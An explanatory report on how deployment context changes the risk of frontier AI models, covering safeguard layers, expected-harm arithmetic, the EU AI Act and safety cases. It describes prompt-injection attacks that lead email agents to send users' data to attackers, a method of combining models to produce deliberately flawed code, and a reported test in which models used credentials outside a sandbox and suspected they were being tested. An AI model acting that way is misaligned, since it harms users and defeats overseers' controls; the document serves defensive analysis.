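# Safety arguments for AI products: how deployment context changes the risk of a frontier model

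## Models, products and safety arguments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models build them into products such as chat apps, browsers that carry out tasks, coding assistants, restricted services for specialists, and programming interfaces that let other firms make their own products. The same model may be used in all of them, but the harm it can cause differs because each product gives it different tools, data, users and supervision.

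Suppose a company offers one model in four ways. The simplest is a chat app without tools. The model answers in text, and nothing else happens until somebody acts on the answer. The model may give the wrong dose for a medicine, or a user may try to get it to provide a recipe for a poison.

The company also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms build the model into their own software. The model may then sit inside a tutoring service, a pharmacy's help line or a fraudster's mailing operation, and the people who trained it may not know which. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI gave this as a reason it may limit access to its most permissive security models on third-party platforms, where it sees less of who the user is and what a request is for. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, the announcement of a later model, OpenAI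 began with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and explained that API deployments "require different safeguards".

The next product is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. It works in the user's browser, signed in to the user's email, so a stranger can reach the model by emailing the user. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to deal with the overnight messages. One of them contains text that an attacker wrote for the agent to read, and the agent looks for bank statements in the inbox and sends them to the attacker, though the user did nothing wrong. The agent could also do damage without an attacker, by sending a confidential reply to the wrong person.

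The last product is a service for vetted security researchers, in which the model does things it refuses to do elsewhere, such as writing working attack code to check that a fix works. A vetted researcher could use it to attack someone, a thief could take over a researcher's account, or the model could attack a machine outside the agreed test.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI had set up three levels of access around GPT-5.5 that spring. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of requests that fail at one level and succeed at the next.

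### Model, system and product surface

In conversation people call any of these products "the model", but the EU's AI Act puts some duties on providers of models and others on providers of systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between models and systems poorly defined. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these to any other components.

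By that test, the instructions a company writes for its chatbot are not part of the model, and neither is a database the chatbot searches. A small set of extra weights, trained later and attached to the original, is part of it. Filters are harder to classify because some are trained networks, which seem to meet the criteria, yet Sun and colleagues class filters as parts of the system. Their boundary otherwise agrees with Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they have an interface.

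In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the judges blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output. Italy faced the reverse problem in 2023, when its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but changes to the service could do little about data the model might already have absorbed.

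A product surface is a way of offering a model to users. Fable 5.2 has at least three: the chat site claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code, and Cowork. The surface can also affect who gets access to a model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme for security work can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. Presumably the product's narrow scope partly replaces that vetting.

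### The layers between a model and its user

Six layers matter most, and the first is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline and on human or automated judgements of its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledges that current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability in place. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the effect. A user without access to the model's parameters can still try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model past its own refusals, for example by rewording a request or breaking it into steps. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

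After training, the maker of the product can add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. It might limit an airline's chatbot to questions about flights. A system prompt is easy to change, but it is only text, and other text can contradict it, whether from a user or in a document written by an attacker. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and calls resistance to such attacks a hard, open problem.

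Tools and permissions determine what a model can do beyond producing text. Tools let it search the web, run code or send an email, and permissions limit which files, accounts and sites those tools can reach. Engineers often run the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else. These limits do not depend on the model behaving well, so they can reduce harm even when other safeguards fail. For example, someone researching a holiday with Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can keep the agent logged out so that it cannot get into their inbox.

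Most filters are classifiers, AI models that score both what the user sends and what the main model produces, and block whatever looks dangerous. Tuning them involves a tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking legitimate work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the announcement of the first Fable model, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic described the protection as equally robust. The drop alone doesn't show whether that is true, because a more accurate filter and a looser one could both block fewer requests.

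In account enforcement, the developer checks who customers are, looks for patterns across many conversations and suspends accounts. This can catch an attacker who splits a harmful request into fragments that each look harmless to a filter. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), reported that OpenAI was shifting its emphasis from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. However, enforcement depends on records of use, and some customers have arrangements under which the developer retains no data from their requests. OpenAI warned that its permissive models may come with limits under such arrangements.

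Human approval is the last layer of protection. ChatGPT's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites it stops if the user moves to another tab. These safeguards depend on the user's attention, so OpenAI also advises people to give an agent narrow instructions. Telling an agent to review the inbox and do whatever seems necessary makes it easier for hidden text to mislead it, even with confirmations.

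Different parties are responsible for these layers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for agents among the model's developer, the deployer who puts it to use, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, the third parties whose sites an agent visits, and users. A harness is the software that runs the model step by step and connects it to its tools. Carelessness by one party can undermine the others' work. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. It also notes that the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

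### Four sources of harm

Which safety layers help depends on where the risk comes from. When a user intends harm, like the person in the chat app who wants the poison or the researcher who attacks a victim, refusals, filters and account enforcement can all help. Human approval does not help, because the user would approve the harmful action.

A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in a web page, email or file to try to redirect an AI system that reads it. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, so checking the user's identity does nothing to stop it, but the user's approval becomes a real defence.

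Early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any AI agent that visited, and models often obeyed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a far subtler example from 2025, an email that outside researchers had reported to the company. It reads like a colleague's follow-up on a staff restructuring, with action items, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails. That figure comes from one email and one request, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed in general.

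OpenAI concludes that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it, and that designers should also limit what a deceived agent can do. Its engineers look for a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The email agent has both. In the chat app without tools, a user might paste in a poisoned document, but the model cannot send anything anywhere.

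The system can also cause harm by mistake, such as by misreading a date or deleting the wrong folder, even when nobody attacks it and it breaks no rule. Filters that look for malice don't catch these mistakes, so tight permissions and a confirmation step are better safeguards.

Finally, a system may pursue its goal in a way its developer or user has forbidden. Anthropic classes this threat to its agent products separately from attacks by outsiders, and has measured it. Help Net Security reported that in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox, so neither figure predicts behaviour in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested,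 which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

### Safety arguments, frameworks and audits

A developer that wants to release a product has to decide whether these layers suffice. The reasoning and evidence it offers that they do is a safety argument. A safety case is a formal safety argument, with claims and evidence for a stated context. OpenAI's April 2026 post on trusted access contains a short informal example. The company wrote that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access. It judged its safeguards good enough for broad deployment of its current models, and said that models made more permissive for security work need more restricted deployment. The post gives no test results to support its judgement of the safeguards.

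Evidence is supposed to come from a more regular process, the frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published protocol for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could enable severe harm and stronger safeguards are required. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with basic relevant training) create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

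Nine of the twelve companies set thresholds of this kind. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and nine state conditions under which they would halt a release. The documents change quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.4. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

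According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually start by testing whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Deployment context counts mainly in that judgement. Safety engineers in older industries start with the deployment context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. On this approach, nobody can assess the robot's risk without considering where it works. The paper contrasts this with frontier AI frameworks, which concentrate on the model's capabilities.

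Developers report much of their testing in a system card, a document they publish at release that describes a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards. Sun and colleagues trace how OpenAI moved from a "model card" for GPT-3 to a "system card" for GPT-4, and how Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7, as the products came to include more than the model itself. Google DeepMind kept the term "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the card covers product-level filters. Readers therefore can't tell from the title alone whether a given result applies to the model by itself or to the model with its filters.

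A bank or hospital that wants to buy an AI agent may want something quicker to check. An enterprise standard is a published set of requirements for how an organisation or product should handle matters such as data security or AI risk. In an audit, an examiner gathers evidence on whether the company meets the requirements, and some audits end in a certificate. Outside scrutiny is long established in other fields. In fields such as aerospace and healthcare, McDermid and colleagues write, developers do much of the safety analysis themselves and independent reviewers check it, generally with more independence where the potential harm is greater. A developer sets its own thresholds in a frontier safety framework, whereas a company under audit usually has to meet requirements written by someone else.

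Does deployment context change a model's risk, and by how much? Do developers' safety arguments for particular products hold up against tests and incidents? Is the reasoning still sound when an enterprise standard or a certificate adopts the form of those arguments?

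## Theory: how a product changes the risk of its model

How much a product changes its model's risk depends on features that vary from one product to another. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, mainly argues that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities. Its appendix lists nine features of a deployment that a developer can adjust if the tests find something worrying. Most are written as questions, such as how many agents run at once, but it is usually easy to see which answers mean more risk.

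| Feature | What it covers | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Users, simultaneous agents, daily calls, applications built on the model | More use gives rare failures more chances to happen |
| Use restrictions | Bans on certain high-stakes applications | A ban lowers risk as far as the developer can enforce it |
| Generality | One model for everything, or narrower versions for particular applications | A narrow version meets fewer kinds of request, so testers can cover more of them |
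| Autonomy | Answering queries or carrying out tasks, and the length of the chain of actions | Longer chains leave people fewer chances to step in |
| Tool use | Web browsing, phone calls, running code, robots, lasting memory | Each tool adds a way to do damage, and some let attackers reach the model |
| Depth of access | Whether users can reach every capability or train the model further | Deeper access makes safeguards easier to remove |
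| Oversight and moderation | How closely the provider watches outputs, and whether it filters them | Closer monitoring stops more harm |
| Global planning | Whether the model can plan across many users' conversations | Separate conversations limit what the model can coordinate |
| Adjustments to the model | Releasing a smaller version, or training away a dangerous capability | A less capable model gives an attacker less help |

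These features affect one another. Long chains of action matter little if the model has no tools, and a provider that can closely read a thousand users' conversations can't do so for a hundred million. Global planning is the least familiar feature. An assistant that sees every conversation could in principle coordinate what it tells all customers, whereas one that handles each customer separately can mislead people one at a time.

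Shevlane and colleagues expected developers to change these settings gradually, exposing a model to more of the world as evidence of its safety built up. They wanted testing to continue after release because users find applications nobody predicted and the developer may later give the model more tools.

### Expected harm

A simple formula brings most of these features together:

Expected harm = number of uses × chance of a dangerous situation × chance that the model behaves badly in it × chance that the outer safeguards fail × severity

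A product's scale sets how many times the model is used. Its tools and use restrictions affect how often a dangerous situation arises. Depth of access affects how the model behaves, since a customer who can train it further may be able to remove its refusals. Oversight affects how often the outer safeguards fail, and the severity of any harm depends largely on what the tools can reach.

The same model might run in two products, a chat assistant without tools and an agent that reads and sends email. The dangerous situation for the chat assistant is a user who wants help with a scam, while for the email agent it is a message containing instructions hidden by an attacker. The figures below cover one month and are all invented.

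| Factor (invented figures) | Chat assistant | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a dangerous situation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the model behaves badly in it | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the outer safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Average severity | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 | $10,000 |

The email agent is used a tenth as often as the other product but has a hundred times the expected harm. Each product encounters 100 dangerous situations, and the model goes wrong in one of them on average. The difference comes from the last two factors, how likely the outer safeguards are to fail and how severe the harm is if they do. The agent's main outer safeguard is a user who may click "approve" without reading, and a hijacked mailbox does more harm than a draft of a scam that somebody still has to carry out.

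The developer could reduce the agent's expected harm to $5,000 by retraining the model to behave badly half as often. A better confirmation step that cut the safeguard failure rate from 50% to 10% would reduce it to $2,000 without changing the model.

In reality the model would probably not have the same 1% failure rate in both products, because refusing a scammer and spotting instructions hidden in an email are different skills. If the model obeyed 5% of hidden instructions, the agent's expected harm would rise to $50,000, and a test of its refusals in chat would not have revealed the higher failure rate.

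Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier events. For instance, the probability that the outer safeguards fail has to be measured on cases where the model has already misbehaved, which may be harder than average for the safeguards to handle. The formula also treats the rate of dangerous situations as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. If the agent became twice as easy to fool, attackers would probably send it more messages, and the harm would more than double.

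Expected harm can also hide the possibility of a disaster. Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if it could cause, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A one-in-ten-million chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected harm of $10,000, the same as the invented email agent's expected harm over a month. Few people would treat the two alike, and no realistic test could measure a probability that small. For such risks, it makes sense to consider first how bad the worst outcome could be, which is roughly the approach behind the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks.

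### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, that chance is about 5% for 10 attempts, 39% for 100, and more than 99% for 1,000.

Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose the success rate is 0.5% because one wording in 200 always works and the other 199 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 0.5% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different wordings has a 50% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better still. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether they varied.

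Limits on attempts can be valuable for the same reason. If a provider suspends an account after ten failed attacks, the 39% falls to about 5% until the attacker opens another account. Suspending accounts does little to protect the email agent, because the attacker needs no account with the provider and can write to as many people as they like. If each message has a 0.5% chance of success, sending one to each of 100,000 agents would succeed about 500 times on average, even if the attempts are not independent.

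### Layers that fail together

Developers often argue that a product is safe by pointing to several imperfect safeguards. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. In general, the combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate times the second's miss rate on attacks that got past the first. If the second filter misses half of those attacks, the combined rate is 5%, and if it misses all of them, the rate stays at 10%.

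Safety engineers in older industries know this problem well. McDermid and colleagues describe common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. They also describe common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several systems almost at once. For example, a burst aircraft engine can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They ask whether such concepts could help judge the strength of AI guardrails.

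AI safeguards may share a weakness. If a company trains its filter on the same examples it used to teach the model to refuse, a request in an obscure language might slip past both. Human approval is less independent than it looks if the user sees only the agent's own summary of its planned action, because an attacker may already have deceived the agent. A rule in the mail software that blocks messages to outside addresses seems more independent, because no wording in an attacker's email can change it.

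The most reliable way to find the combined failure rate is to run the same attacks against the whole product and count how many get past all its safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without additions such as filters and tools. Comparing the two results would show how much difference the additions make.

### The case for judging the system

In the invented example, the hundredfold difference in risk came entirely from the product. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, the question of whether a model is safe is meaningless without a context of use.

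The essay's first example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing emails. The essay argues that biological weapons pose a similar problem because most of a terrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

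Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and blacklists of web addresses can stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also consider it far easier to spot misuse by reviewing an account's past activity than to build safety into the model.

Engineers have had the same difficulty with physical components. The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows them to analyse a component independently of the vehicle that will use it. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on an electric motor for cars, found this hard in practice. A manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel or only at the rear, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

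They call assessing a system where people will use it "downstream safety". In this view, the risk of even a worrying capability such as autonomy depends on what the model uses it for, which might be generating pictures of cats or searching for signs of cancer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should train models to refuse requests for them.

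### The case for judging the model

The opposing view is that some capabilities are dangerous in any product because the product's protections may not last. If a thief copies the model's parameters, the filters, permissions and account checks stay on the developer's servers. In the formula, the chance that the outer safeguards fail rises to 100%, and the developer can no longer control the number of uses. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

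Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or the model itself applies them harmfully. They warned that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk even in a restricted, small-scale release. Products for the developer's own staff may need testing too, since a coding assistant could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's software.

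Product-by-product assessment also misses common cause failures. If a thousand companies build on one model, each might correctly find that its own product carries a small risk, yet a single universal jailbreak could defeat many of the products on the same day.

Users can also combine services. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with models that are now long out of date. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, such as an upload page that lets an attacker place files where they don't belong. The strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, usually complied but couldn't write a program that worked. So the researchers asked Opus for a secure program, without mentioning a flaw, and then had Llama add one.

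The combination succeeded in 43% of 300 test cases, while neither model alone did better than about 3%. Letting one model do both steps brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from combining models, not just from splitting up the task. The gain varied between small models. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B went from zero to 4%. These rates are approximate, because GPT-4 judged the results and Claude had written the test questions. Success tended to rise with the quality of both models, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve.

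In other tests, the weak model also split up the task. It invented harmless problems related to the forbidden one, passed them to the strong model, and used the solutions as a guide.

Both camps can cite these results. Opus behaved exactly as its developer would have wanted and the attack still succeeded, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that refusals cannot prevent misuse. But filters around Opus would probably have done no better, since it received an ordinary programming request and returned a secure program. Opus added to the risk because it was good at programming and the attacker also had access to another model. Even a careful safety argument leaves out that second model if it covers only one product.

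### Replies from each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to the worry about theft is that defences at the target still work. An email scanner can catch a phishing message from a stolen model as easily as any other. They also ask for a measure of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. If attackers can freely download something almost as capable, stealing a model gains them little. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.

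Estimates of marginal risk go out of date quickly, and the further a restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.2 is ahead of publicly downloadable models, the more a thief gains by stealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. The argument for relying on those defences is strongest where the target can survive some failures, as a company can survive an occasional phishing email. It is much less clear that the argument applies to an engineered pathogen, where a single failure may be disastrous.

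Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI policy, disputed the essay's general claim in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor came close to the same position in a correction to their essay, which had originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule. They withdrew the example because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile sacrifice for many developers, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

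By that reasoning, a refusal is worth building into the model when it blocks little legitimate use. Refusing to give detailed help with assembling a weapon probably meets that condition. Refusing all bioengineering requests does not, because it would make the model useless to many scientists.

The system view seems the better guide to frequent, limited harms such as fraud or a leaked inbox, where changing permissions can matter more than changing the model. For rare and very large harms, the model's capabilities matter in every product, and a safety argument needs evidence of how well the developer protects the parameters. It must also cover what users could do with harmless-looking answers outside the product.

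### Two units of regulation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses both approaches. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

An AI system's risk classification depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit as high-risk examples. If one company builds a model into a recruitment tool and another builds the same model into a holiday planner, only the recruitment tool has to meet the high-risk requirements, which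 include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The definition relies on the provider's documents. But according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentator's summary, a provider cannot escape it by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or general positioning promote them. A customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties.

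These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Some other rules for systems already apply. Since 2 August 2026, for example, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

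Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. These duties apply to the model itself, and the Act recognises that a provider may supply it through an API, as a download or as a physical copy.

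Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had called a similar threshold of 10²⁶ rather arbitrary. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk also doubted the 10²⁵ threshold. They wrote the guidance with about 5 to 15 providers in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

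That guidance is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of meeting the duties for models. Providers may also show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's chapter on safety and security (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems. Under the chapter, these providers should still consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Its list of risk sources overlaps heavily with the 2023 list of deployment features, including tools, numbers of users, human oversight and release strategy. It adds theft of the model and interactions with other AI systems.

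Companies that sign the Code commit to testing a model with tools and supporting software equivalent to those it will have in the products they plan. They must update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if new tools or integrations materially undermine their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. A company that deliberately makes such a change to the model must finish a full new assessment before putting the change on the market.

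The Code requires safeguards that suit the company's release strategy and can withstand attempts to remove them. Its examples include giving API access only to vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and initially withholding the parameters from public download. Signatories also commit to protecting the parameters against theft until they publish or delete them. They are exempt from this commitment if their model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, which is an application of the marginal-risk argument.

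The deployment context can affect whether a model counts as having systemic risk. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation. A company that adds a browser to its chat product may therefore face new duties for the underlying model.

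## Safety cases: formal arguments for a stated context

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to explain why they consider a model's risk acceptable. Engineers in older industries set out such reasons in a safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers do the same.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The regulator set goals, and each company had to work out how to meet them and explain why its methods were good enough, whereas before it had to show that it had followed the regulator's rules. The rationale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), is that developers and operators know their systems best and that detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing technology. Other British industries followed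 after their own disasters. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Safety cases also became routine in military aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing such arguments as diagrams. But after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted the risk that a safety case becomes a paper exercise that does little for safety.

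There is little hard evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, and Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible.

### Scope, objective, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, one of which is its scope. The scope describes the system and its setting, including whether users reach the model through an API or can download it, and specifies which later changes the case allows for. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

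The objective defines "safe enough". In the same sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) stated their objective in words instead, as "no unacceptable cyber risk". They thought that nobody could yet reliably check a frontier model against a number, and that using one would make the methods look more rigorous than they were.

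The argument links the objective to the evidence by breaking the objective into smaller claims that would together establish it, until each claim is specific enough to check. One way to do this is decomposition, which splits a claim into parts and needs a further claim that no part is missing. Another is substitution, which replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. A developer might replace "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" with "the model fails this set of hacking exercises", and would then have to show that the exercises resemble real hacking.

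The evidence can include test results, expert judgement and records of how the company works. Authors also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof. Showing that it followed its own safety framework isn't enough. If the developer argues that its model is below a capability threshold, it also has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

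### A safety case for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop adds a chat agent to its website, using a frontier model through an API. The agent can read the shop's help pages and the signed-in customer's own orders, but it can't change anything, and it passes difficult questions to staff. The shop expects 20,000 conversations a month. These tools, permissions, users and limits form the agent's operating envelope, the conditions within which the shop has assessed and approved it. All the figures are invented.

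The shop's top claim is that, within this envelope, the agent will cause customers and the shop less than $3,000 in losses a month. An agent can cause a loss by taking an action, revealing information or giving a wrong answer, so the shop breaks the top claim into a claim about each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot change orders, accounts or payments | The list of its tools, and a test in which the order system rejected every attempt to change a record |
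| The agent cannot reveal another customer's data | The order system checks the customer's login itself, and it refused all 5,000 test requests for somebody else's order |
| Wrong answers cost less than $3,000 a month | Staff checked 2,000 trial conversations and found 10 misleading answers, which cost $15 each on average to put right |

Ten misleading answers in 2,000 conversations is a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, 20,000 conversations would produce about 100 misleading answers, which would cost $1,500. The trial may have understated the rate by luck, but even at 0.9%, near the top of the plausible range, the cost would be about $2,700.

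This case would fail if the company that supplies the model had replaced it with a new version since the trial. All 2,000 conversations would then have involved the old version, and the shop would have no evidence about the answers its customers now receive. The claims about records and data would still hold, because the order system enforces those limits whatever the model does. The shop could support the remaining claim again by repeating the trial, if it found out about the change.

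Now suppose the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. The claim that the agent cannot change payments is no longer true.

The claim about wrong answers fails too. If 2,000 conversations a month concern refunds and the agent wrongly pays out in 0.5% of them, it will make ten bad payments, costing up to $2,000. Adding the $1,500 for misleading answers could push the total over the limit in the top claim. The true rate is also probably higher than 0.5%, because nobody in the trial could make money by deceiving the agent. Some customers will now lie about broken tables, and a customer who finds a story that works can use it again or share it.

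The claim about customer data may still hold. If the refund tool uses the same login check, the old tests are still relevant, though nobody has run them on the new tool. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that no evidence transfers from one deployment to another. Under that rule, the shop would need new evidence for all three claims. That may be excessive for a login check that doesn't depend on the model, but the tests are easy to repeat, and the rule would stop the shop from relying on the old 0.5% figure.

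### Which arguments carry over to another product

Goemans and colleagues distinguish between an inability argument, that a model could not cause the harm even without any safeguards, and a control argument, that it could not cause the harm given the safeguards in place. The shop's claim that "the agent cannot change payments" is a control argument, even though it sounds like a fact about the model. The model could have paid refunds if the shop had given it the tool.

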